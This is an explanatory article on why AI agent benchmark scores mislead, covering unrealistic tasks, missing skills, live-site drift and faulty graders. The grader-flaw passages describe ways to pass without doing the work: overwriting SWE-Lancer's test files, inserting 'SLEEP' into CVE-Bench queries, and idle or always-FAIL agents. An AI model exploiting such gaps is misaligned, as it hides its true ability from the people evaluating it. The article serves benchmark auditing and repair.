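# How AI agent benchmarks mislead: unrealistic tasks, missed abilities and gameable graders

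## How an agent's run becomes a score, and what the score assumes

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It receives the current state of a website, desktop or other computer system, takes an action such as a click or a typed command, receives the result, and repeats this until it declares the task finished. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of these tasks, each with an automatic check. Developers run an agent on every task and publish the percentage it passes. AI companies quote these percentages when they release models, and a reader who sees "86% on OSWorld" will naturally take it to measure how well the model uses a computer.

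That number depends on several pieces of software besides the model. The environment is the website, virtual machine or other system in which the agent acts. The harness connects the model to the environment and determines what the model sees (such as a screenshot or a text outline of the page) and which actions it can take. Each run produces a trajectory, the record of everything the agent saw and did. A grader then decides whether the run passes. Some graders are a few lines of code written for a single task, while others are LLM judges, language models that read the agent's answer or its trajectory.

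### A web task

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains 812 web tasks. In one, the agent must post to ask "whether I need a car in NYC". It has to find the right board on a discussion forum, open the form for a new post, write the question and submit it.

The forum looks like Reddit but runs on the tester's own machine. Zhou and colleagues built it from open-source software, along with an online shop, a code-hosting site and a system for managing a shop's content, and filled all four with data sampled from real sites. They added a map, a calculator, a scratchpad and a copy of English Wikipedia. A script resets everything to the same starting state. The researchers hosted the sites themselves because real websites block bots and change their content, which would give two agents tested a month apart different tasks.

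The harness can show a page as raw HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a compact text outline of the page's links, buttons and text. In the original experiments, the models got the tree, with a number attached to each element, and answered with commands such as "click [1582]" to press the "Add to Cart" button. This is much easier than finding the button in a screenshot.

When the agent stops, the grader fetches the address and text of the newest forum post. The run passes if the address contains "/f/nyc" and the text contains "a car in NYC". The grader checks nothing else, so an agent that posted the question twice or edited an unrelated page would also pass.

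Other WebArena tasks ask for an answer in words, which the benchmark checks in three ways. One check requires an exact match, as when the agent must name the customer with the most cancellations. A looser one requires only that the answer include certain strings, such as a name and an email address. For answers that can be phrased in many ways, such as a comparison of walking and driving times, a GPT-4 judge decides whether the answer means the same as the reference. Some tasks are impossible. One asks for the shop's contact number, which the shop's site does not give, so the expected answer is "N/A".

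The best agent in 2023, built on GPT-4, passed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students attempted a sample of 170 tasks and completed 78.24%. In half of their failures, the students misread the request or left the task unfinished.

The GPT-4 figure also shows how much a harness can change a score. Zhou and colleagues at first told GPT-4 to stop if a task looked impossible. It gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks and scored 11.70%. Removing the instruction, with the same model and the same sites, raised the score by nearly three points but made GPT-4 worse at recognising the impossible tasks.

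WebVoyager, another widely used web benchmark, instead sends agents to 15 live websites. Testers can't check those sites' databases for a record of a booking or a post, so an LLM judge grades the run. In *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025), for example, a model that can read images gets the task description and the run's screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded.

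### A desktop task

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a whole computer instead of just a browser. Its 369 tasks run on a virtual machine with Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer whose complete state a tester can save and restore, so every run can start from the same point and the agent's mistakes don't damage anything real.

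In one task, the user has downloaded an episode of *Friends* to practise listening. The agent must extract the subtitles from the video and save them as subtitles.srt in the same folder. Before the run, a configuration file restores the saved machine and, for many tasks, also downloads files and opens programs, so that the agent starts with work already in progress. The harness then sends the model a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both. The model replies with short pieces of Python code that move the mouse and press keys. It can also answer WAIT, DONE or FAIL, the last to report that the task is impossible.

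Xie and colleagues print the full run of an agent built on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. It took four actions:

1. It clicked at the top of the video player's window, looking for a menu.
2. It opened the desktop's search screen, typed "terminal" and pressed Enter.
3. In the terminal it typed a command that copied the subtitle track into subtitles.srt.
4. It typed another command that saved a copy of the video without subtitles, and then declared the task done.

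To grade a run, a "getter" function first pulls evidence from the machine, such as a file, a browser cookie or a program's settings. An "evaluator" function then compares that evidence with what the task requires. For the video player, some graders compare the resulting files with a reference and others read the player's configuration. The 369 tasks use 134 different evaluator functions, and each task's check took about two hours to write and examine. Each task usually scores 1 or 0, though some award a fraction for partial success. OSWorld's score is the average over all tasks.

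The subtitle run was a fair pass, since the user never asked for a particular method. But the agent completed the task with two typed commands and barely used the video player. The pass is therefore weak evidence that this agent could navigate the player's menus, which is the sort of skill people usually have in mind when they talk about desktop agents.

Of the 369 tasks, 268 involve a single application and 101 involve several. Thirty are deliberately infeasible because they ask for a feature the software has dropped or never had, and the agent passes these by answering FAIL. Many published results cover only 361 tasks. According to the *OSWorld* website run by XLANG, the group that maintains the benchmark, testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive and often fail to start because of network and login problems.

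### OSWorld scores from 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, the best agent on OSWorld, GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree, scored 12.24%. With screenshots alone, no model scored above 5.80%. The later scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' official results that Yutori last updated on August 7, 2026.

| Date | Agent | Step limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
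| April 2024 | GPT-4 with accessibility tree | 15 | 12.2% |
| July 2025 | OpenAI computer-use-preview | 50 | 31.3% |
| July 2025 | Agent S2.5 with o3 | 100 | 56.0% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten runs per task | 100 | 72.6% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 100 | 80.4% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 100 | 90.2% |
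| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0% |
| Human baseline (2024) | Computer science students | – | 72.4% |

Agents passed the human baseline in December 2025, at first only with a framework that ran every task ten times. By April 2026, single models scored above it using only the screen. The highest score on the leaderboard, 90.2%, came from a framework that can also write and run code.

The rows are not all directly comparable. In July 2025 XLANG repaired tasks that users had reported as faulty and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified, so every row after the first uses the corrected tasks. Scores also depend on the step limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The framework around the model can matter even more. With the same step limit, OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% by itself and 56.0% inside Agent S2.5. Most entries come from a single run,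 so a gap of a point or two between neighbouring entries means little.

Agents did become far better at these tasks, and none of this comes close to explaining the whole rise. By November 2025, one framework had already reached 64.2% under the original paper's 15-step limit.

Xie and colleagues got the 72% human figure by testing computer science students who had basic software skills but had never seen the tasks or the programs. The students did well on short tasks but completed only 49.57% of those that take a person more than three minutes, and 46.67% of those in the email program. So 72% is roughly what a bright newcomer achieves on the original version of the tasks. An office worker who uses a spreadsheet every day would presumably do better, so a score of 90% doesn't show that a model outperforms that person. The maintainers have since released a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, and OpenAI's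 *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 72.6% on it for the company's model.

### Four premises behind the score

Suppose an agent scores 80% on a desktop benchmark and somebody concludes that it can do desktop work. That conclusion needs four premises.

1. The tasks resemble the work.
2. An agent can complete a task only if it has the ability that the benchmark names.
3. Between them, the tasks call for every ability that the work needs.
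4. The grader gives a pass if, and only if, the agent did the task.

They fit together in a particular way. Correct grading turns "passed 80% of the tasks" into "completed 80% of the tasks". If no task has a shortcut, completing them shows that the agent has the ability in question. To get from there to the workplace, the tasks must also look like real ones and leave out nothing important. A different fault breaks each link:

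| Premise | Fault that breaks it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks resemble the work | Unrealistic instructions, files or websites | Too high or too low |
| Only the named ability completes a task | Shortcuts | Too high |
| Tasks call for every ability needed | Gaps in coverage | Accurate for the tasks, too high for the work |
| A pass if, and only if, the agent did the task | False passes, including those that agents get by gaming the grader | Too high |
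| | False fails | Too low |

Benchmark faults can make scores too low as well as too high, though discussions of them tend to focus on inflated scores. Concluding from a score of 20% that an agent *cannot* do the work requires partly different assumptions from trusting a high score. One is that any agent with the ability could complete the tasks, which is false if a website is down or the instructions contradict the check. Another is that the grader never rejects correct work.

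A little arithmetic shows how the two kinds of grading error combine. Let *t* be the share of tasks that the agent really completes, *a* the share of undone tasks that the grader passes anyway, and *b* the share of completed tasks that it fails. The published score is then

*s* = *t*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *t*)*a*.

With *a* and *b* both at 10%, an agent that completes 80% of the tasks scores 74%, and one that completes 10% scores 18%. The grader's errors lower the strong agent's score and raise the weak one's, shrinking the gap between them from 70 points to 56. Real graders' errors are less uniform because they cluster on particular tasks and ways of working. Still, the example explains why a benchmark can have many wrong verdicts and an average that looks sensible.

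### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The most systematic early attempt to audit benchmarks for such faults appeared in July 2025. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, name two conditions that a trustworthy result must meet. Task validity holds when an agent can complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability that the task targets. Outcome validity holds when a positive result from the grader truly indicates that the agent completed the task. Put together, the two conditions form a chain of equivalences:

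has the ability ⇔ completes the task ⇔ gets a pass.

Outcome validity is the premise that verdicts are correct. Task validity combines the premise about shortcuts with its converse, that a capable agent must be able to succeed. Neither condition requires the tasks to resemble real work or to cover all of it, so a benchmark could fully satisfy both with tasks that nobody needs done.

To turn the two conditions into something developers could apply, Zhu and colleagues collected benchmarks from eight AI companies' model announcements and technical reports from January 2024 to March 2025, and added benchmarks that had won awards at academic conferences. From the 78 they found, they chose 17 agentic benchmarks to study. OSWorld, WebArena and WebVoyager are included because OpenAI had used them to present its Computer-Using Agent. The team then gathered known faults in these benchmarks, good practice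 from software testing and lessons from building its own benchmarks.

The resulting Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 43 items: 10 on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on reporting. They cover, for example, whether the harness clears all leftover data before the next task, whether the agent can reach the answer key or pass by listing every possible answer, and whether anyone has measured how often the LLM judge agrees with people. Zhu and colleagues scored ten open-source benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied, and ran experiments to measure the faults they found.

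Seven of the ten had faults in outcome validity, seven had faults in task validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Some of the measured effects were large:

- In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything.
- KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points because its test inputs varied too little.
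- WebArena's string checks and LLM judge inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points. In one case an agent had to find the time to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. It answered 45 minutes plus 8 minutes. The reference answer was 63 minutes, and the judge passed it. (The figures describe WebArena before its later repair.)
- In OSWorld the error went the other way. Websites had changed their layout since 2024, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, and a leading agent's score on that group came out 28 points too low.

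*AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post by ddkang, gives the 28% figure as an underestimate on OSWorld, without mentioning that it covers only the Chrome tasks. Thirteen of OSWorld's 369 tasks are affected, which can lower the overall score by at most 3.5 points. That is a much smaller error, though still enough to reorder neighbours on a leaderboard.

The "seven out of ten" counts should be read with similar caution. Judging by Zhu and colleagues' item-by-item results, a benchmark is counted if it fails even one item in the category. SWE-Lancer is counted because an agent could rewrite the tests, and MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, is counted because its prompt does not state which versions of Python and other tools the agent has. The post by ddkang summarises the task faults as shortcuts or impossible tasks in seven of ten benchmarks, which overstates the problem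 of a missing version number. The measured effects are much better evidence than the counts.

Only one of the ten benchmarks, MLE-bench, came with any measure of statistical uncertainty, so readers of the other nine had no guidance on whether a two-point lead was due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark on which agents attack vulnerable websites. One type of attack sends a database a SLEEP command to make it pause. The grader counted this attack as successful whenever the word SLEEP appeared in the database log, so agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed the command. This flaw alone had inflated results by 32.5%.

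### The agent that did nothing

The best-known case from the audit concerns τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which tests agents on customer service. The agent talks with a simulated customer, follows a company's written policy, and can look up and change records in a database. One part covers an airline, and another covers a shop.

In a typical airline task, a customer asks the agent to cancel a ticket and refund it. A competent agent looks up the ticket, sees that it is non-refundable, checks the policy and refuses. The grader then compares the final database with the expected one, which is the same as the original because the right response is to refuse. For some tasks the grader also checks the agent's replies for required words, but this task has none.

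A program that returns an empty answer and stops would pass this task, because it leaves the database unchanged. It would pass without looking up the ticket, reading the policy or replying to the customer. Zhu and colleagues found that such a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline part. Zhu's slides on the same work, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, instead compare the do-nothing agent with OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which had also scored 35%.

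The premise about ability fails here. If the task is to leave the records as they should be, the grader is right to pass a silent agent, but the pass no longer shows that the agent understands ticket rules. Zhu and colleagues present the case this way, as a failure of task validity. Their detailed scoring complicates this a little, because τ-bench satisfies all ten task items and loses its points under outcome validity, for having answers that are too easy to hit by accident. That scoring makes sense if the task is to deal with the customer's request, because silence does not complete that task and the pass is false. The label depends on how the task is defined, and it affects the repair. A developer could rewrite the tasks so that silence never leads to the right final state, or make the grader require evidence that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer no.

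Because an idle program scores 38%, scores near that level are hard to interpret. A score of 35% could come from an agent that passed only tasks requiring no action, or from one that failed all of those and solved 56% of the rest. The GPT-4o agent scored below the idle program, so it must have failed some tasks that require no action. Unless those runs crashed or didn't finish, the agent failed them by changing a record it should have left alone.

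Repeating the test does not lower the score of a program that always does nothing. Benchmarks sometimes report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts, to expose unreliable agents. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The do-nothing program gets 38% on both, for any *k*. A real agent that handles most requests but sometimes fails has a pass^k that falls as *k* grows, so increasing *k* makes the do-nothing program look better by comparison.

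Web and desktop benchmarks have a smaller version of the same weakness, also because they include impossible tasks. In WebArena, the LLM judge accepts an empty reply where the right answer is "N/A", and an agent that does nothing passes about 4.4% of the tasks. On OSWorld, a script that answered FAIL to everything would pass the 30 infeasible tasks and score 8.1%. That would have beaten 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024, though they did notice that some models gave up readily and got undeserved passes. An eight-point floor matters much less now that leading agents score near 90%. A one-line script is enough to find this floor, but of the ten benchmarks in the audit, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, had a published score for anything so simple, which was a search engine.

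## Tasks that differ from real use

Benchmark developers need tasks that fit in a short prompt, run the same way hundreds of times and produce a result a grader can check. Real requests often don't meet these requirements, so developers simplify the requests in several ways. Fixing one simplification doesn't fix the others.

### How tasks become unrealistic

The most obvious simplification is length. Each extra step gives an agent another chance to go wrong. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right, and never recovers from a mistake, would finish 90% of five-step tasks but only 36% of fifty-step ones. Agents do notice and correct some mistakes, so the real decline is gentler, but a high score on short tasks can still hide a low one on long tasks. (OSWorld's harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, has longer tasks.)

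A task can also be too self-contained, with everything the agent needs on one website. *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026) has 870 tasks that are closer to a data analyst's job. In one, the agent has to find a university's enrolment figures by racial and ethnic group, compare them with national trends, and write a report with recommendations for the planning committee. This task still leaves out the colleagues a real analyst would have to consult.

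Benchmark prompts also often tell the agent more than a user would. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which introduced the model behind the web-browsing agent Operator, included a small trial of this effect. The agent had to find a London concert hall for 150 people at under £90 an hour, with parking and wheelchair access. It succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt gave an end time and suggested looking in the site's filters, but in only 3 of 10 without those hints. Few users would think to mention the filters. The trial is only suggestive, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the hints made no difference.

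Developers can add such hints to a whole benchmark. According to OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025), the company's WebArena prompts included tips for each site. OpenAI told the agent, for example, where the shop's management system lists all its reviews, and that "main", in the name of a code branch, often means "master". A new employee might get a briefing like this, but somebody who wants a quick errand done won't write one. OpenAI's agent had these tips when it scored 58.1% on WebArena. On WebVoyager, the company gave the model only the benchmark's own questions.

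The choice of websites also affects an agent's score. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) tested Operator on 15 sites. Operator completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com, so a benchmark with a few more sites like Apple's would have given it a higher score. Home-made copies of websites tend to be easier than the real sites because they lack many of the date pickers, pop-ups and endlessly scrolling pages.

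Many tasks also have little to do with paid work. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark that simulates a workplace, attributes this to how researchers find their tasks. WebArena's developers, for instance, reviewed what their own team had been doing online, which produces tasks that are realistic for computer science academics.

### *An Illusion of Progress?*

By early 2025, two developers were reporting scores of nearly 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark for web agents. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) doubted that web agents were that good. They pointed out that a language model had written many of WebVoyager's tasks, using older tasks as seeds, and that most tasks needed little navigation.

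Researchers built a web agent that could only write a Google query, open one of the results and check whether the answer was there. They tested it on a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks and graded the results by hand. It succeeded on 51% of them.

They then assembled a harder benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They drew 650 tasks at random from Mind2Web, an older collection written by crowd workers, and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. They also discarded vague tasks and any site that used CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out). The final set has 167 original Mind2Web tasks, 24 that they rewrote, 34 from a related benchmark and 75 new ones on high-traffic sites.

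Xue and colleagues sorted the tasks by how many steps a person needed. The 83 easy tasks take up to five steps, the 143 medium ones six to ten, and the 74 hard ones at least eleven. The search agent solved 22% of a sample of 100 tasks. It solved nearly half of the easy tasks in the sample but only 3% of the hard ones.

Six proper agents then attempted all 300 tasks. Each started on the relevant website and was told not to use Google Search. At least two people graded every run from its actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. The table compares the results of these agents, all now obsolete, with developers' published WebVoyager scores.

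| Agent (tested by April 2025) | Published WebVoyager score | Online-Mind2Web, human-graded | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 87.0% | 61.3% | 25.7 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | – | 56.3% | – |
| SeeAct | – | 30.7% | – |
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% | 59 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 56.0% | 29.0% | 27 |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% | 45.2 |

The 56.0% comes from OpenAI's announcement, which gives it for the best previous computer-use model without naming the model. It was presumably Claude 3.5.

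Harder tasks explain part of the fall. The cleanest evidence is the search agent's drop from 51% to 22%, because the same researchers graded it by hand on both benchmarks. Longer tasks were also harder for the six real agents, whose average success fell by 31.6 points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard.

But the two columns differ in more than their tasks. Human graders replaced LLM judges for several agents, and the open-source agents had to stop after 25 steps. Browser Use, whose score fell the most, started with an especially generous one. Akkil and colleagues report that its developers left out 55 tasks as impossible and rechecked by hand only the runs that their automatic grader had not passed, which could only raise the score. Xue and colleagues did not run the six agents on WebVoyager under their own rules, so it is unknown how much of the 59-point drop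 came from the tasks.

Easy tasks alone can't explain Operator's 87% score on WebVoyager either. Even if Operator had solved every task that a search could solve, it would have needed to complete about 73% of the others to reach that score. On Online-Mind2Web, 57.7% of its errors involved filters and sorting, often because it missed or misapplied a price range or a date.

Xue and colleagues also stress that several new agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent released in early 2024. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E all ran on the same GPT-4o model from August 2024, so the result shows that three different frameworks made almost no difference to one model, not that a year of work achieved nothing. The gaps between them, at most 2.7 points, are well within what chance could produce on 300 tasks.

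### Online-Mind2Web after 2025

Agents have since nearly solved this benchmark. OSU NLP has outsourced the human grading for its *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* to Careerflow, whose page *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists 97.67% for Hark's Handoff agent and 97.3% for Yutori's Navigator n1.5. A November 2025 version of Navigator scored 78.7%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8% for that model working from screenshots alone.

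Steel.dev's *Online Mind2Web* points out that different judges can give the same agent different scores, so OpenAI's figure is not directly comparable with the human-graded ones. Careerflow, which charges developers $3,500 to grade a full set of runs, has at least one apparent mistake on its leaderboard. The row for ACT-2 repeats, to the decimal, the results that Steel.dev gives for ACT-1 from August 2025. Still, several developers report scores over 90%, and grading would have to be very bad to give such scores to agents like those of early 2025.

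Scores on Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard are much lower. The top score is 42.33%, for GPT-5 running in SeeAct, but the maintainers have stopped adding new models.

The gap that Xue and colleagues found in 2025 was real, and agents later closed it on the same tasks that had exposed it. Those tasks are more varied than WebVoyager's, but many are still simple. One is to "open the reviews of a recipe with beef sirloin", and another is to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. The researchers removed vague requests and sites with CAPTCHAs, which made the grading fairer but the benchmark less realistic, because users often make vague requests and websites do try to block bots. A score of 97% therefore shows that agents can follow clear instructions on sites that don't block them.

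*ClawBench* (2026) has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites. Agents must submit or change things as well as look them up, and the harness prevents real-world side effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did substantially worse on ClawBench than on older web benchmarks.

### Emergence AI's audit of WebVoyager

Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI tried to repair WebVoyager itself. Two people read all 643 tasks. About 15% hardly needed a web agent, because a language model would probably know the answer or could find it with one search. One such task was to find the men's 100-metre world record, and another was to find the release date of a *Guardians of the Galaxy* film.

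Other tasks were unclear about what the user wanted. The instruction to "book" a hotel near the Louvre usually meant only that the agent should find one. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates, most of which have passed. Developers had updated these dates in different ways, which changes the difficulty because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. Some developers had also made tasks easier. The company Skyvern, for example, changed a task to ask for a cookie recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five, which is much easier to find.

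The revised benchmark has 535 tasks. Each names the website the agent must use, and a script fills in dates a fixed number of days ahead. The team replaced the trivial questions with harder ones, such as finding an Adobe earnings release and reading off the company's profit target for the next quarter. People grade every run against written criteria, and two graders agreed 95.9% of the time.

Operator scored 68.6% on this version, whereas OpenAI had reported 87%. Akkil and colleagues present the difference as evidence that their method is more rigorous. They list OpenAI's grading method and number of deleted tasks as unknown, but OpenAI had published that it removed 35 broken tasks and used GPT-4o to grade the runs. OpenAI also warned that results from different dates might not be comparable, and described most WebVoyager tasks as "relatively simple".

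The 18-point gap does not show that OpenAI's figure was 18 points too high, because Emergence AI changed the tasks, the rules and the grading together. It did not run Operator on the original tasks with its own graders, which would have separated these effects. Emergence AI also makes a competing web agent, Agent-E. But Xue and colleagues had no competing product, and they measured 61.3% for Operator on different tasks. Operator scored between 60% and 70% in both human-graded tests, which makes it hard to believe that it could complete nearly 90% of the tasks people might give it on the web.

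### Comparing benchmarks with the labour market

Adding websites and clarifying instructions doesn't make a benchmark's tasks resemble real jobs. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how closely the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks do.

The researchers used O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and their activities, to build two maps. One covers fields of work, with 23 job families such as management and legal work, and the other covers skills, with 41 activities such as "getting information". They sampled tasks from each benchmark until more tasks added little new, ending up with 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 then read each task and picked every matching branch of both maps. In a check of 90 examples, agreement between two people and the model was about 90%. The researchers then used official figures on employment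 and median pay to compare each field's share of benchmark tasks with the number of people who work in it and their total earnings.

Programming and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but account for 7.6% of US employment. That mismatch alone might not matter much, since many other jobs are physical and software skills are useful in many fields, but the benchmarks also have few examples from fields where people already work mostly on computers. Management is among the best-paid fields, and Wang and colleagues classify 88% of its work as digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples belong to it. Legal work is 70% digital and has 0.3% of the examples.

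The tasks also concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and barely test dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues think developers choose tasks largely for convenience, because some kinds of work are easy to describe in a prompt and check. A manager's decision can be hard to check because it may have no agreed right answer and its results may take months to appear.

For the web and desktop benchmarks, the coverage figures are:

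| Benchmark | Job families with at least one matching task | Skills with at least one matching task |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 30.4% | 34.1% |
| OSWorld | 30.4% | 46.3% |
| WebArena | 39.1% | 43.9% |
| GDPval | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| All 43 benchmarks | 56.5% | 85.4% |

GDPval has the broadest coverage, and its tasks require models to produce work such as spreadsheets and presentations. OSWorld covers seven of the 23 job families (30.4%).

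These figures overstate coverage, since one matching task is enough to count a whole family. The matching task also may not be a realistic piece of the job. Adding up a column of expenses could count as accounting, although it is only a small part of an accountant's work. Wang and colleagues also distinguish between matching a type of work and representing it realistically, and report that 27% of tasks call for a single skill.

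Other benchmark developers have used job data too. OSWorld 2.0's developers wrote their tasks first and then sorted them into occupational groups, using rules that GPT-5.5 helped to define (*OSWorld 2.0*, 2026). Generic file management and formatting often fitted several groups equally well, so the developers marked those labels as low-confidence. TheAgentCompany's developers instead used O\*NET to find jobs that many people do, then wrote tasks to suit them. This gives more reason to think the tasks represent the jobs, because labelling a task afterwards doesn't change what it involves.

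### The Remote Labor Index

A more direct solution is to test agents on work that somebody has already paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave agents real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and roughly 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

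This is probably the best evidence so far that agents' progress extends beyond artificial tasks. An agent can't reach 41% here by looking up trivia or finding the right filter. But the best model still fails at most of the projects, and its success rate is far below what other professional benchmarks suggest. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83% of comparisons on GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. GPT-6 Astra, a later and stronger model, succeeded on only about a fifth of the freelance projects. OpenAI describes GDPval's tasks as "well-specified", which may be one reason for the difference. The two benchmarks also cover different kinds of work and use different judges.

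Freelance projects are jobs that a client can describe to a stranger and buy as a finished product, so they leave out much of what salaried employees do, such as keeping track of a project for months or persuading a colleague to help. The index also scores only the finished product, so an agent can succeed by typing commands instead of using a program's menus, as one did on OSWorld's subtitle task.

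Wang and colleagues could map only nine projects from the index. These involved five of the 23 job families, but nine is too few to show how broad the whole index is.

### Can easy tasks predict performance on hard ones?

A benchmark can be useful without resembling real work. Licensing authorities test drivers with eye charts, which look nothing like driving. If agents that score higher on simple web tasks also do better on hard jobs, developers could keep the simple tasks, which are cheaper to run and easier to grade.

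GPT-4o running in Browser Use scored 81.1% on WebVoyager but 13.2% on WebDS, a data analysis benchmark where people reach about 90%. Its WebVoyager score is therefore a very poor estimate of how much data analysis it can do. But if every agent's score fell in the same way, a buyer could still use WebVoyager scores to choose between agents.

Differences in published WebVoyager scores did not carry over to Online-Mind2Web. Claude 3.5, Agent-E and Browser Use scored 56%, 73% and 89% on WebVoyager, but all three scored between 28% and 30% on Online-Mind2Web. Some of the original 33-point spread probably came from different grading and deleted tasks, so this is stronger evidence against the published scores than against easy tasks in general.

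Comparing the easy and hard tasks within Online-Mind2Web is fairer, because agents attempt both under the same rules. Steel.dev and Careerflow give separate results for 11 versions of agents, leaving out the doubtful ACT-2 row. These are six of them:

| Agent | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 49.4% | 6.8% |
| SeeAct | 60.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 77.1% | 55.4% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 90.4% | 32.4% |
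| Navigator, November 2025 | 90.1% | 71.1% |
| Navigator n1.5 | 100% | 96.1% |

The agents rank in much the same order on easy and hard tasks. The rank correlation across all 11 is about 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. The gaps between agents can differ a lot, though. Claude 3.7 and the older Navigator were level on easy tasks, but Navigator completed more than twice as many of the hard ones, so someone looking only at the easy tasks would have had no basis for choosing between them. "Hard" here also only means that a task takes a person eleven steps or more, so the correlation is little evidence of how agents would rank on a freelance project.

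There is also some evidence from outside benchmarks. OpenAI quotes a customer who tested GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 websites for property taxes and homeowners' associations. The model succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time, compared with 73–79% for earlier models. The OSWorld-Verified score rose from 47.3% for GPT-5.2 to 75.0% for GPT-5.4, so the benchmark and the customer's results at least moved in the same direction. However, OpenAI chose the quotation, and repetitive work on web portals resembles benchmark tasks more than most real work does.

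Easy tasks lose whatever predictive value they have when agents approach the maximum score. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a benchmark of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, working only from screenshots. The leading models lost most of their points on two tasks that involve following a drawn line, so the order of the top four depends on those two. The company tried to make the benchmark harder but could not find fair tasks that separated the best models on browser use.

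Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98% on the office benchmark, succeeded on about 21% of the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5.2 did roughly twice as well on the Index. The office benchmark could not have shown a difference that large, because a model could beat their scores by at most two points.

To show that a simple benchmark predicts performance on harder work, researchers would have to run many agents on both, with the same harnesses and equally strict grading. The agents would have to score below the maximum on the simple benchmark and well above zero on the harder work. On WebDS, for example, GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B performed about equally badly, which left little difference to predict. The relationship would also have to hold for new agents, including those whose developers trained them on similar simple tasks, because such training can raise the simple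 benchmark score without improving performance on the harder work.

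## Live websites, frozen copies and memorised solutions

A web or desktop benchmark has to use either live websites or frozen copies. Live sites are more realistic, but they change, block bots and can't be reset after a run, which is why WebArena hosts its own. A frozen copy, such as WebArena's forum or OSWorld's virtual machine, presents a task identically every time, so a script that repeats a list of actions that worked once will succeed again without looking at the screen.

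### How live websites change a score

OSWorld is mostly frozen, but its virtual machine has an internet connection. Epoch AI, a research group, found that about 10% of the 361 commonly used tasks depend on live data. In one, the agent must find the cheapest New York hotel on TripAdvisor for two adults next weekend. The grader looks for certain elements at exact positions in the page's code. If TripAdvisor wrapped its search results in one more invisible box, a person wouldn't notice, but the grader would no longer find those elements and every agent would fail.

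XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that a team of about ten people spent two months working on some 300 reported faults in OSWorld, many of which involved websites. Speedtest.net had removed an export button that one task needed. Bookings had run out of valid dates, so the team extended the booking period from four months to more than eight. It moved a ticket-buying task from SeatGeek to a similar site, and listed TripAdvisor among the sites that were hard to reach. The team also began building controlled pages to replace fragile sites, and OSWorld 2.0 uses self-hosted services.

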